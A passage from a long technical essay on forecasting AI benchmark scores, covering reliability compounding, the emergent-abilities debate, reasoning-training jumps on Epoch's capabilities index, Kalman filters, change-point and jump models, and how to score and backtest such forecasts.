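| 99% | 82% |

Raising per-step reliability from 70% to 80% barely changes the task score, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 70 points. One more point of reliability adds about 0.3 points to the score when reliability is around 80%, and about 7.5 when it is around 95%. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, an agent at 70% would almost certainly score zero, so its later improvement would seem sudden.

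A forecaster who knows the number of steps L can calculate the per-step success rate p from the benchmark score S, using p = S^(1/L). A score of 12% on 20-step tasks implies a success rate of about 90% per step, and p may follow a much straighter line over time than S. But real tasks rarely have a known number of independent steps, and agents can sometimes repair their mistakes, so giving partial credit for completed steps is a more practical way to see progress before the first full success.

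ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule makes scores rise sharply as an agent needs fewer actions. According to The Decoder, each level's score is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared and capped at 1. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1%. If it cuts its actions from eight times the human number to four times, then twice, then the same number, its score rises from 1.6% to 6.3%, 25% and 100%. This resembles the actual sequence of model scores, 1.5%, 7.8% and 30.2%, though those also depend on how many levels each model finished.

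Because the score is capped at 1, it can miss progress at the top of the scale. ASCII.jp reports that, with OpenAI's settings, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than people on average. A model that used half as many actions as Astra would score almost the same, so scores would plateau while efficiency kept improving.

A minimum requirement can also turn steady progress into a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one flew across without stopping in 1919. The record then jumped because it reflected years of earlier gains in speed all at once. AI agents may face similar thresholds, for instance if a benchmark gives credit only to agents that can operate a web browser.

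AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps equal to more than about ten years of past progress as rare, but it excludes the moment when a metric first rises from zero. Scores on new AI benchmarks often start at zero because designers choose tasks that current models can't do. Historical rates of discontinuity are therefore of little use for forecasting scores in the first year of a hard new test.

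### The dispute over emergent abilities

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers argued about whether language models improve smoothly with scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They collected dozens of examples. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance as training compute increased, then rose sharply past a certain point.

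Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score had created most of these jumps. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so the p^L calculation applies with digits as steps. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used larger test sets, even the small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tasks appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

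This was a strong reply about arithmetic, but not every sharp turn is an artefact of how tasks are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even under a continuous score.

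Researchers later also examined whether forecasters could predict the turns in benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) placed about 100 public models on a few common dimensions of ability and found that several supposedly emergent skills followed predictable S-curves. That same year, Schaeffer and colleagues explained why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. These scores depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options do not change with scale in any simple way.

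The dispute was about model size rather than dates, but its lesson also applies to forecasts over time because training compute has grown fairly steadily. A smoother score helps predict when a model will begin to succeed, but the sudden success is still real. Someone who needs software to complete a tax return gets no value from 19 correct steps out of 20, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one to forecast for that person.

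### Whether reasoning training was different

There is a strong case that jumps on individual tests are artefacts. Squared scoring, new harnesses and steep slopes can account for much of the jump on ARC-AGI-3, and most of it disappears on a composite scale. But none of these factors explains why progress on the composite sped up in 2024.

People who think some jumps are real point to changes in method. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, which share a base model. In Epoch AI's September table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7. Their 90% intervals do not overlap. The 6.6-point gain equals about a year of progress at the rate for non-reasoning models. Compute estimates collected by Epoch AI imply that R1's extra training added only about 18% to the compute used for V3, so a large increase in scale can't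 explain the gain.

A training method can produce a jump in the skills it targets without improving every skill at once, and the gain from reasoning training varied by model and measure. R1's time horizon on METR's first suite was 27 minutes, compared with 18 for V3, which is about half a doubling, or four months of progress at the original seven-month doubling time. Google's experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only a point above the ordinary version on the ECI, though the ordinary version's interval is 13 points wide. Reasoning training also had no visible effect on the trend in the WeirdML coding tasks.

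Epoch AI estimated from the data when the ECI trend changed slope. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also ends before that release. At first sight, this counts against reasoning as the cause of the change.

However, that analysis required the two lines to meet at the bend, which rules out a jump. If the frontier did jump in September, a model without jumps could match the higher scores afterwards only by starting the faster growth too early. The later Epoch AI study allowed separate lines for reasoning models and other models. On the current data, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, and the gap widens to 8.3 points by February 2025.

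The evidence for some kind of bend is decent but not overwhelming. In the April analysis, the bent line had an AIC 5.2 points lower than a single straight line, and it did better in about 90% of resampled datasets. The growth rate after the bend was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. These figures come from 17 frontier points, which aren't enough to distinguish a jump from a bend without outside knowledge, such as the release date of the first reasoning model or a comparison like V3 and R1.

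Reasoning training probably caused a real but moderate jump in scores, followed by faster growth that mattered more. The fitted growth rate rose from 6 to 14 points a year, and the extra growth exceeds the initial gap of 4.7 points after about seven months. A forecast that treated o1-preview as a one-time jump would have been accurate for autumn 2024 but far too low for 2026.

Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring systems that track several indicators in real time and can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. When a new score looks suspicious, the most informative checks are to rerun the previous model under the same protocol and to see whether scores on other benchmarks moved too. It is harder to estimate how often real jumps happen, because the ECI has had only one clear candidate since GPT-4, which is very little evidence for predicting when the next will come.

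## Allowing for jumps in a dynamic model

In a local linear trend model, the Kalman filter splits a jump between the level and the growth rate. The gains set the proportions, whatever caused the jump.

### Overshooting and lagging

Suppose a score arrives every quarter, and each point of forecast error raises the estimated level by 0.6 points and the estimated growth rate by 0.8 points a year. The series is at 130, its true growth rate is 6 points a year, and the filter's estimates of both are correct. For simplicity, the scores have no noise.

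Then a level shift adds 6 points. The filter forecast 131.5, and the score is 137.5. The filter raises its estimate of the level by 3.6 points instead of 6. It also raises its estimate of the growth rate from 6 to 10.8 points a year, even though growth hasn't changed. The next score is still above the forecast, so the estimated growth rate rises again, to 11.8. The error doesn't change sign until the third score, when the estimated growth rate starts to fall.

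If growth instead rises from 6 to 14 points a year, the first error is only 2 points, and the filter needs more than a year to learn the new rate. The table gives the resulting errors in forecasts for one year ahead, in points:

| Scores since the change | After a level shift of 6 points | After growth rises from 6 to 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | −7.2 |
| 2 | +5.3 | −5.4 |
| 3 | +5.4 | −3.6 |
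| 4 | +4.3 | −2.2 |
| 6 | +1.9 | −0.5 |

No fixed gain works well for a level shift, a slope change and a lucky score alike. Lower gains make the filter steadier but slower to adapt. With gains of 0.3 for the level and 0.2 for the growth rate, the worst overshoot after the level shift is 3.0 points instead of 5.4, and a lucky score 3 points above the true level moves the one-year forecast by 1.5 points instead of 4.2. But four scores after the slope change, the one-year forecast is still 8.3 points too low, compared with 2.2 for the higher gains.

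### The filter at o1-preview

The same gains can be applied to the real ECI values around o1-preview. These values come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, so nobody had them in 2024. The filter starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00 in June 2024 with growth of 6 points a year, between the 3 and 11 that a forecaster could have defended at the time. It predicts 131.4 for September. o1-preview scored 135.77, 4.4 points above the prediction, so the filter raises its estimated level to 134.0 and its growth rate to 9.5 points a year.

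A forecaster could also have read the whole surprise as noise, as a level shift, or as faster growth since June. Each reading gives a different forecast for o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025:

| Reading of the o1-preview score | Growth, points a year | Forecast for o1 | Forecast for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6 | 133.0 | 136.8 |
| Level shift | 6 | 137.3 | 141.2 |
| Slope change | 25 | 142.4 | 158.4 |
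| Kalman filter | 9.5 | 136.5 | 142.6 |
| **Actual score** | | **142.7** | **150.0** |

The filter's forecasts were too low both times, by 6 and 7 points. After o1's score, the filter raised its estimated growth rate to 14.4 and forecast 149.4 for GPT-5, which was almost exactly right. With the lower gains, the forecast after o1 was only 142.4. The high gains gave the better forecast because growth did speed up after the jump, whereas the filter is usually wrong to raise its growth rate after a level shift.

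Giving the filter data on every strong model, as recommended earlier, would have made it slower to adapt. New versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 132.7 and 134.3 that autumn, and including them lowers the forecast for o1 by about a point. Neither was a reasoning model, and a filter with a single level cannot represent a frontier that has split into reasoning and non-reasoning models.

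### How many more scores it takes

A 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations if the errors are Gaussian, so o1-preview's interval of 132.2 to 139.3 implies noise of about 2 points. (Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index now reports a 90% credible interval for each model, so a forecaster can repeat this for any score.)

With noise of that size and a known old trend, luck and a lasting 4.4-point jump differ by 2.2 standard deviations after one later score and by 3.1 after two. Telling a level shift from faster growth takes longer because the evidence has to come from the slope after the jump. With quarterly scores, the standard error of that slope is 5.7 points a year after two later scores, 3.6 after three and 2.5 after four. Growth rates of 6 and 14 points a year therefore differ by 1.4, 2.2 and 3.2 standard errors, so the forecaster has to wait nine months to a year to tell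 them apart.

In the real series, o1 scored within half a point of the slope-change forecast, so a forecaster might well have concluded in December that growth was now 25 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would have reached 149.5 by the end of March 2025, compared with 139.1 under the level-shift reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, about 5 points from each, because there had been both a jump and a more moderate rise in the growth rate.

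Forecasters faced the same problem again in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, 5 points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted before Astra, gives 167.9 for that date, with a 90% interval whose upper end is about 174. A level shift of 3.7 points at Astra, followed by growth at the old 14 points a year, predicts 171.6 for Fable 5.2, too low by little more than one standard deviation of the noise. Growth of about 28 points a year since June fits both scores almost perfectly. But Fable's score is just one data point, as Bogaart and colleagues note, and Epoch AI changed its scoring method around then, which moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average.

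Data on unreleased models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a change in slope. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that public models alone are compatible with a single step up at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but that this explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. If so, the slope has changed, but most forecasters can't check this because they have only the public series.

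### Heavy-tailed noise

The simplest remedy is to use a noise distribution in which very large errors are more likely than under a Gaussian. An error beyond four standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 16,000 under Gaussian noise, whereas an error beyond four times the scale of a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a chance of about 1 in 60. A filter that assumes Student t noise therefore gives an extreme score less weight.

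A closely related method limits the error that enters the update. If F is the variance of the forecast error and c is a chosen cutoff,

v* = v if |v| ≤ c√F, otherwise v* = ±c√F

and the filter multiplies its gains by v* instead of v. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects in nonstationary time series with state-space models* (2018) justifies this kind of change by rewriting each Kalman update as a small least-squares problem, to which standard robust regression applies. Ordinary scores keep their full influence.

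In the ECI example, F is 10, so a common cutoff of 1.345 standard deviations limits errors to 4.25 points. An outlier 10 points too high would then raise the one-year forecast by 6 points instead of 14. But the limit hardly changes the response to o1-preview, whose error was 4.39, and it reduces the response to o1, which was the best evidence that progress had really changed. This lowers the forecast for GPT-5 from 149.4 to 147.1, further from the actual score of 150.0.

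Heavy tails in the score noise therefore protect against bad measurements but slow the response to real jumps. Heavy tails in the level shocks do the opposite, because the filter then attributes a large surprise mainly to a level shift. *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* (2020) allows for unusually large shocks in the score, the level and the slope in one model. It warns that a large slope shock may become detectable only many observations later, so the method has to revise its earlier explanation.

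The thickness of the tails is another parameter, and estimating it depends on the most extreme errors. A dozen records contain one or two of these at most, so a forecaster has to choose the thickness. More flexible versions rely even more on assumptions. Wu and Matteson (2020), in *Trend and Variance Adaptive Bayesian Changepoint Analysis and Local Outlier Scoring*, give every date its own shock sizes, with priors that shrink most of them, because they found a single shared size inadequate for most real applications.

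An alternative is to let the noise level drift, but *State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl*, which applies such a model to inflation, notes that a large enough outlier produces a false spike in estimated volatility. On a benchmark series, one odd test result could widen the intervals for several releases afterwards.

### A level-shift term

An analyst who believes a jump happened at a particular release can add it to the model:

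yₖ = xₖ + δsₖ + εₖ

where sₖ is 0 before that release and 1 from then on, and δ is the size of the jump. If the analyst has no prior view of δ, the first score after the jump goes entirely into estimating it and has no effect on the growth rate. This would have removed the whole overshoot in the opening example. It is also what Durbin and Harvey did with the seat-belt law.

*Robust Monitoring of Time Series with Application to Fraud Detection* (2017) shows how a jump can distort the estimated trend when a model has no level-shift term. In a simulated series of 150 observations with one level shift, the standard program X-13 missed the shift, and its estimated trend bent upwards there. A method with an explicit level-shift term detected the shift.

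Adding the term for o1-preview gives the level-shift forecast in the earlier table, 137.3 for o1, which is slightly better than the plain filter's 136.5. But once o1 arrives, the GPT-5 forecast is lower with the term (147.1) than without it (149.4), because the term discards the first sign of faster growth. An analyst can also add a slope term, but estimating it requires at least two scores after the break, and a precise estimate takes nine months to a year, as calculated above.

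A jump can add more parameters than it appears to, because its date must also be estimated unless it comes from outside the scores. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reviews methods that estimate unknown break dates by finding the split that gives the smallest squared errors. These methods need data from both sides of the break, so they only work retrospectively, and a search over many dates will always find one that improves the fit.

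### Regime switching

The economist James Hamilton (not the Hamilton who fitted Weibull curves to AI agents) published the best-known version of regime switching in 1989. He modelled US economic growth as alternating between two unobserved states, expansion and recession. Each state has its own growth rate and a fixed chance of switching to the other.

For AI progress, the states might be slow growth at 6 ECI points a year and fast growth at 14. Let p be the probability of the fast state before a new score arrives, and L_fast and L_slow the probability densities of that score under each. Then

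p_new = p L_fast / (p L_fast + (1 − p) L_slow)

The model allows for a switch between slow and fast growth before the next score. Suppose the chance of a switch between scores is 10%, the gain from one score to the next has a standard deviation of 2.8 points around its expected value, and growth is certain to be slow at the start. The probability of fast growth is then 20% after o1-preview, 52% after o1 and 45% after Gemini 2.5 Pro. The forecast growth rate is the average of the slow and fast rates, weighted by their probabilities, which is about 10 points a year after o1.

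Half a year after the jump, the model's probabilities still did not clearly favor either growth rate, even with a fast rate taken from later scores. Hamilton could estimate his two growth rates because recessions recur. The ECI has clearly sped up only once, so the chance of switching is almost entirely an assumption. The model also cannot produce a third growth rate unless the forecaster adds a third state.

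### Online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) doesn't require a fixed list of states. It tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change, and keeps a probability for every possible value. At each new score, either the current run continues or a new one begins. In simplified form,

P(run r continues) ∝ (1 − H) × P(r) × L_r

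P(new run) ∝ H × L_new

Here H is the chance of a change at each score, L_r is the probability density of the new score if run r continues, and L_new is its density if a new run has begun. The forecast is a mixture with one component for each run length, weighted by the probability of that run length. Components with a short run use only recent scores, so they adapt at once but have very wide intervals.

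Suppose a change comes once in ten scores on average, so H is 0.1. Suppose also that the first score after a change is spread around the old forecast with a standard deviation of 6 points instead of the usual 3.2. o1-preview's error of 4.4 points is about equally probable with or without a change, so the chance of a change rises only from 10% to 10.5%. If a new run starts with a growth rate of 10 points a year, give or take 8, o1's score then raises the chance of a change at one of the two releases to 38%.

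With H at one in thirty, the chance after both scores is just 15%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes H as controlling the method's sensitivity, and with so few scores the result depends heavily on it. The basic method can also mistake an outlier for a change. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends it to handle both, but telling them apart still requires later observations.

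### A forecast with random jumps

All the remedies so far concern a jump that may already have happened. A jump process also allows for future ones. Jumps arrive at random with an event hazard of λ a year, and each adds an amount with mean m and standard deviation s to the level. If growth is g a year, the frontier's expected gain over h years is

gh + λhm

and the jumps add λh(m² + s²) to the variance of the forecast.

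To use this to forecast the ECI's gain over one year, we can assume growth of 14 points with a standard deviation of 3, which is about what Epoch AI's interval for the start of 2027 implies. The series has had one clear candidate for a jump in the 3.7 years since GPT-4, so 0.25 jumps a year is a reasonable guess. We can assume that jumps average 5 points, close to the 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's two trend lines in September 2024, with a standard deviation of 2.

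At that rate, the year has a 78% chance of no jump, 19% of one and just under 3% of two or more. Without a jump, the gain is centred on 14 points with a standard deviation of 3. With one jump it is centred on 19, and the standard deviation rises to 3.6 because the size of the jump is uncertain. Mixing the cases by their probabilities gives the third row below:

| Jumps a year | Median gain | 80% interval | Chance of gaining more than 20 points |
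|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 10.2 to 17.8 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 10.3 to 18.8 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 14.8 | 10.6 to 20.5 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 11.0 to 23.0 | 21% |

Adding jumps widens the interval almost entirely at the top, and the median barely moves at the lower jump rates. A forecaster who only wants a central estimate could leave jumps out, but someone preparing for unusually fast progress who left them out would underestimate the chance of a 20-point gain in a year by a factor of five.

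(The baseline growth rate has to exclude past jumps. A line fitted straight through September 2024 already includes one, and adding a jump process on top would count it again.)

Jumps in the growth rate matter more over longer periods. At 0.25 jumps a year, level jumps of this size add an average of 3.75 points over three years, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If each jump instead raised growth by 8 points a year, as the change from 6 to 14 did, jumps would add an average of 9 points, with a standard deviation of 12.

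### One past jump and no date

The table's precision is misleading because the jump rate is estimated from a single event. With the time-invariant prior of Sevilla and Erdil, one jump in 3.7 years gives an 80% interval of 0.03 to 0.62 jumps a year, or between one every 35 years and one every 19 months. If a forecaster counts the rise to Fable 5.2 as a second jump, the best estimate doubles to 0.54 a year, roughly the rate in the last row of the table. The size of a jump is no more certain, because it depends on the baseline chosen for past growth.

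The model also gives no date for the next jump. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) points out that, with a constant hazard, the distribution of the time until that jump does not depend on the observed data. A hazard that rises with time since the last jump would give a more definite date, but estimating its shape requires several past intervals between jumps.

Any warning therefore has to come from outside the series. If z is an indicator such as the growth of computing power, the forecaster can let the jump rate depend on it:

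λ = λ₀ e^(bz)

where λ₀ is the rate when z is zero and b sets how strongly the indicator matters. Someone who thinks a promising new training method doubles the rate from 0.25 to 0.5 moves down one row in the table. But with one past jump, the data can't estimate b. Any indicator that happened to rise before September 2024 will seem to have predicted it.

Computing power is an example of how much room this leaves for hindsight. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Without a lag, this indicator pointed to a slowdown just as the ECI sped up, but with a lag of about a year, it correctly predicts the speedup. We can't determine which lag is right from a single episode.

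*AI #196*, by thezvi, describes another measure, proposed by OpenAI: its models' pretraining perplexity, or how well they predict text before any further training. This might give early notice of better base models, but it would not have signalled the clearest jump of the last period. DeepSeek's R1 scored far above V3 on the ECI, although both have the same base model and therefore the same pretraining perplexity.

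The success of AI agents on research tasks is closer to a possible cause of faster progress. OpenAI reports that its agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. But this success also measures present capability, so it may rise with the ECI rather than before it. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including to non-public evidence. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can use METR's conclusion but can't build a dated series from the underlying evidence.

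The objection about hindsight also applies to break dates. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, describes a test that splits the trend at an earlier model and divides the slope after it by the slope before it. If the analyst picks that model after looking at the scores, the ratio will tend to exaggerate the acceleration.

Searching through indicators has the same effect. If ten irrelevant indicators each independently have a 20% chance of rising in the quarter before a jump, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The forecaster can avoid this by writing down the indicator, its lag and its effect on the jump rate before the next jump. Until the forecaster has tested that rule on several jumps, the assumed effect should be modest. Doubling the rate is a defensible judgment, but multiplying it by ten would let one unproven indicator dominate the forecast.

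## Testing forecasts and comparing the methods

A state-space or hazard model is worth the extra work only if it predicts scores released after the forecast more accurately than a simpler model. Forecasters can test this by using only the data available at some past date to predict the scores that followed, or by publishing forecasts and waiting for new scores.

### Running a fair test

To test what a method would have forecast on 1 January 2025 for 1 July 2025, a tester may use only scores that were public on 1 January, from the benchmark version in use that day. New scores can change old ECI estimates, so the tester has to refit the whole index for every starting date. The o1-preview example in the previous section used values from September 2026 without this refitting, so it shows how the filter behaves but doesn't test its forecasts.

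The outcome needs an equally strict definition. Costa's minimum requirements for a dated forecast include the exact model, agent software, tools, judge and computing budget, as well as a backtest with rules frozen in advance. In a survey of AI forecasters for 2025, which Epoch AI later graded, some outcomes were not measured consistently. Most of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, were changed in July 2025. On FrontierMath, the starting score of 24% was OpenAI's own figure for o3, but the final score came from Epoch AI's evaluations, in which o3 had reached only 18.7%.

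The tester should also fix the forecast distance before seeing any results, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves mainly at six months. Windows, decay rates and Kalman filter variances should also be fixed in advance. If a tester picks the gain that would have worked best in 2024 and 2025, only data from 2026 onwards can test it.

Every test should compare the method with two baselines. The no-change forecast repeats the latest record, and the straight-line forecast extends the past trend on a logit or logarithmic scale. A frontier series can't fall, so beating the no-change forecast shows only that the frontier moved. If the frontier rises 14 ECI points a year, the no-change forecast is about 7 points too low after six months. The straight-line forecast is harder to beat, particularly if it gives recent scores more weight.

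Comparing forecasts with even a trivial baseline can be informative. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six AI models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. None got more than 53% right, while always answering "no" would have got 57% right.

### Scoring a number, an interval and a probability

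The root mean square error (RMSE) scores the central forecast:

RMSE = √(Σ(forecast − outcome)² / n)

If three forecasts miss by 1, −2 and 5 points, the squares are 1, 4 and 25, their average is 10, and the RMSE is 3.2 points. The mean absolute error, which some of the studies below use, is 2.7 points for the same forecasts. The RMSE is larger because squaring gives the 5-point miss more weight.

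Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If seven of ten 80% intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 70%. Coverage is easy to game, because a forecaster who knows nothing about AI could reach exactly 80% by giving four extremely wide intervals for every extremely narrow one.

The Winkler score closes this loophole by penalizing wide intervals. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. For example, if the outcome is 152, the intervals 146 to 154 and 142 to 158 score 8 and 16. If the outcome is 156, the narrow interval scores 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 and the wide one still scores 16.

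The Winkler score can differ between methods with similar coverage. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) compares 90% intervals whose width is based on all past forecast errors with intervals based only on recent errors. One step ahead, they covered 90.1% and 89.3% of outcomes, respectively, so both were well calibrated, but the intervals based on recent errors had a 14% lower Winkler score.

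The log score evaluates the whole forecast distribution. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

log score = −½ ln(2πσ²) − (outcome − μ)² / (2σ²)

Here are the scores for three forecasts that are all centred on 150:

| Standard deviation | Log score if the outcome is 152 | Log score if the outcome is 158 |
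|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.2 | −15.5 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −5.6 |
| 6 | −2.8 | −3.6 |

Under the log score, the most confident forecast gains almost nothing when it is nearly right and loses heavily when it misses by 8 points. One surprising result can therefore determine which model scores better, particularly when only one of them allows for jumps. The tester should publish the score for each date as well as the average.

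For events, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a 70% chance of a new record within three months scores 0.09 if a record is set and 0.49 if it isn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that makes forecasts, uses the Brier score because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty. The log score is proper too, and so is the Winkler score for intervals that leave equal chances on either side. (The log score also works for events, as the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It punishes false certainty without limit, whereas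 the Brier score can't exceed 1.)

Testers can convert a forecast of a crossing date into a set of event forecasts by asking whether the crossing will happen within three, six or twelve months. They can then use the same questions to compare hazard models with simulations from a state-space model.

### What ten forecasts can prove

Ten forecasts are too few to show that 80% intervals are well calibrated. If eight of ten independent intervals contain the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for their true coverage runs from about 44% to 97%. If only five do, it runs from 19% to 81%, which still just includes 80%. An 80% chance of detecting that "80%" intervals really cover only 60% of outcomes requires about 36 independent intervals. At one forecast every six months on a single benchmark, collecting them takes 18 years.

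Starting a new forecast every month adds little information, because consecutive twelve-month forecasts share eleven of their twelve months. If progress is unexpectedly fast or slow in one of those shared months, both forecasts will miss. If such surprises are independent from month to month, 25 monthly forecasts over three years measure the average error about as precisely as two or three non-overlapping ones would. Similarly, one test set in *AIA Forecaster* contains 1,610 forecasting questions, made by asking 322 questions at five dates each, so it has at most 322 outcomes.

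Comparing two methods is somewhat easier, because the same surprises affect both methods' errors and much of their effect cancels. If the errors are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, detecting that one method has a 10% lower RMSE takes about 150 independent forecasts at a 5% significance level and 80% power. A 20% difference takes about 45, and a 30% difference about 27. Only seven non-overlapping half-year windows fit between GPT-4's release and November 2026.

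Adding benchmarks helps, but they aren't independent either, because one strong model can raise them all. If the differences in squared error between two methods have a correlation of r across benchmarks, then k benchmarks are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty benchmarks are worth three. Seven windows on twenty benchmarks are then worth about 21 independent forecasts, and not the 140 that a simple count would give.

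### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published forecasts of agent benchmark scores, using the two-parameter sigmoid described earlier in the discussion of fixed curves. They first tested six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it, and predicts the score either directly or through a measure of general ability.

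They tried two such measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The other was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The test used 38 models and six benchmarks, with three expanding windows. These were the average errors for frontier models, in percentage points:

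| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using release date to predict either measure of ability, and then ability to predict the score, worked better than fitting scores directly to release date, by a quarter to a third. But some of the test windows were only two months long, and each included few frontier models, so the ranking of the six methods is uncertain. All six use fixed curves. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings as the measure of ability, which are public for nearly all frontier models.

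They made two forecasts for January 2026 on both SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and Cybench (professional hacking competitions), one for the best agents anyone had built and one for models running in their own simple agent software. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 matches human experts, they had results only from lightly optimized agents.

The survey that Epoch AI graded covered the same three benchmarks and two more. Its 421 participants made their forecasts around the start of 2025. The table gives the survey's median and, from Pimpale and colleagues, the forecast for the best agents where there was one:

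| Benchmark | Best score at the time, including o3 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | | 40% | 40.7% |

The trend forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. On all three, they were closer than a forecast of no change, which would have been too low by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the new reasoning models and might be too conservative, as it was on Cybench and RE-Bench.

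The RE-Bench miss is hard to interpret because the outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. The forecasts for simple agents, 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, can't be graded against these outcomes. Grading them would require running the newer models in the same simple software.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast dates, expecting a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026. That score was reached about a year early. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful for planning. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, with an interval starting in October 2025. The score was still 80.9% at the end of 2025, which rules out only the first few months of that interval.

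Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts from the human survey had an RMSE of 12 points, compared with 35 for a forecast of no change. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the human forecasts and the trend method missed in the same direction by similar amounts. On RE-Bench, the human forecasts were far closer to the actual score than the trend method's.

Epoch AI's review found two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some participants hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny. The second group was forecasting which results would become public, and a model fitted to past scores has no term for companies' decisions to publish.

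Luck probably contributed to the near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release. The median of forecasts made before that news was about 30% below the outcome, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors largely cancelled when all the forecasts were combined. A Kalman filter with a high gain would also overshoot after a jump.

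Participants could add 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 valid intervals (81%) contained the outcome. This is weak evidence of good calibration because there were only five outcomes, each shared by 127 to 149 intervals. Coverage ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. It was 58% for the annualized revenue of AI companies, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. A similar surprise on one of the benchmarks would have made the group look overconfident. Fewer than half of the participants gave intervals, and those who did may have been the more careful ones.

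### Fixed models on newer questions

The closest published comparison of dynamic methods with a straight line on AI benchmarks is in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), but it concerns a different kind of series. The paper takes a fixed model's scores on questions about each past year's news or medical papers and forecasts how the same model will score on the next year's questions. These scores change because the questions change, not because frontier models improve.

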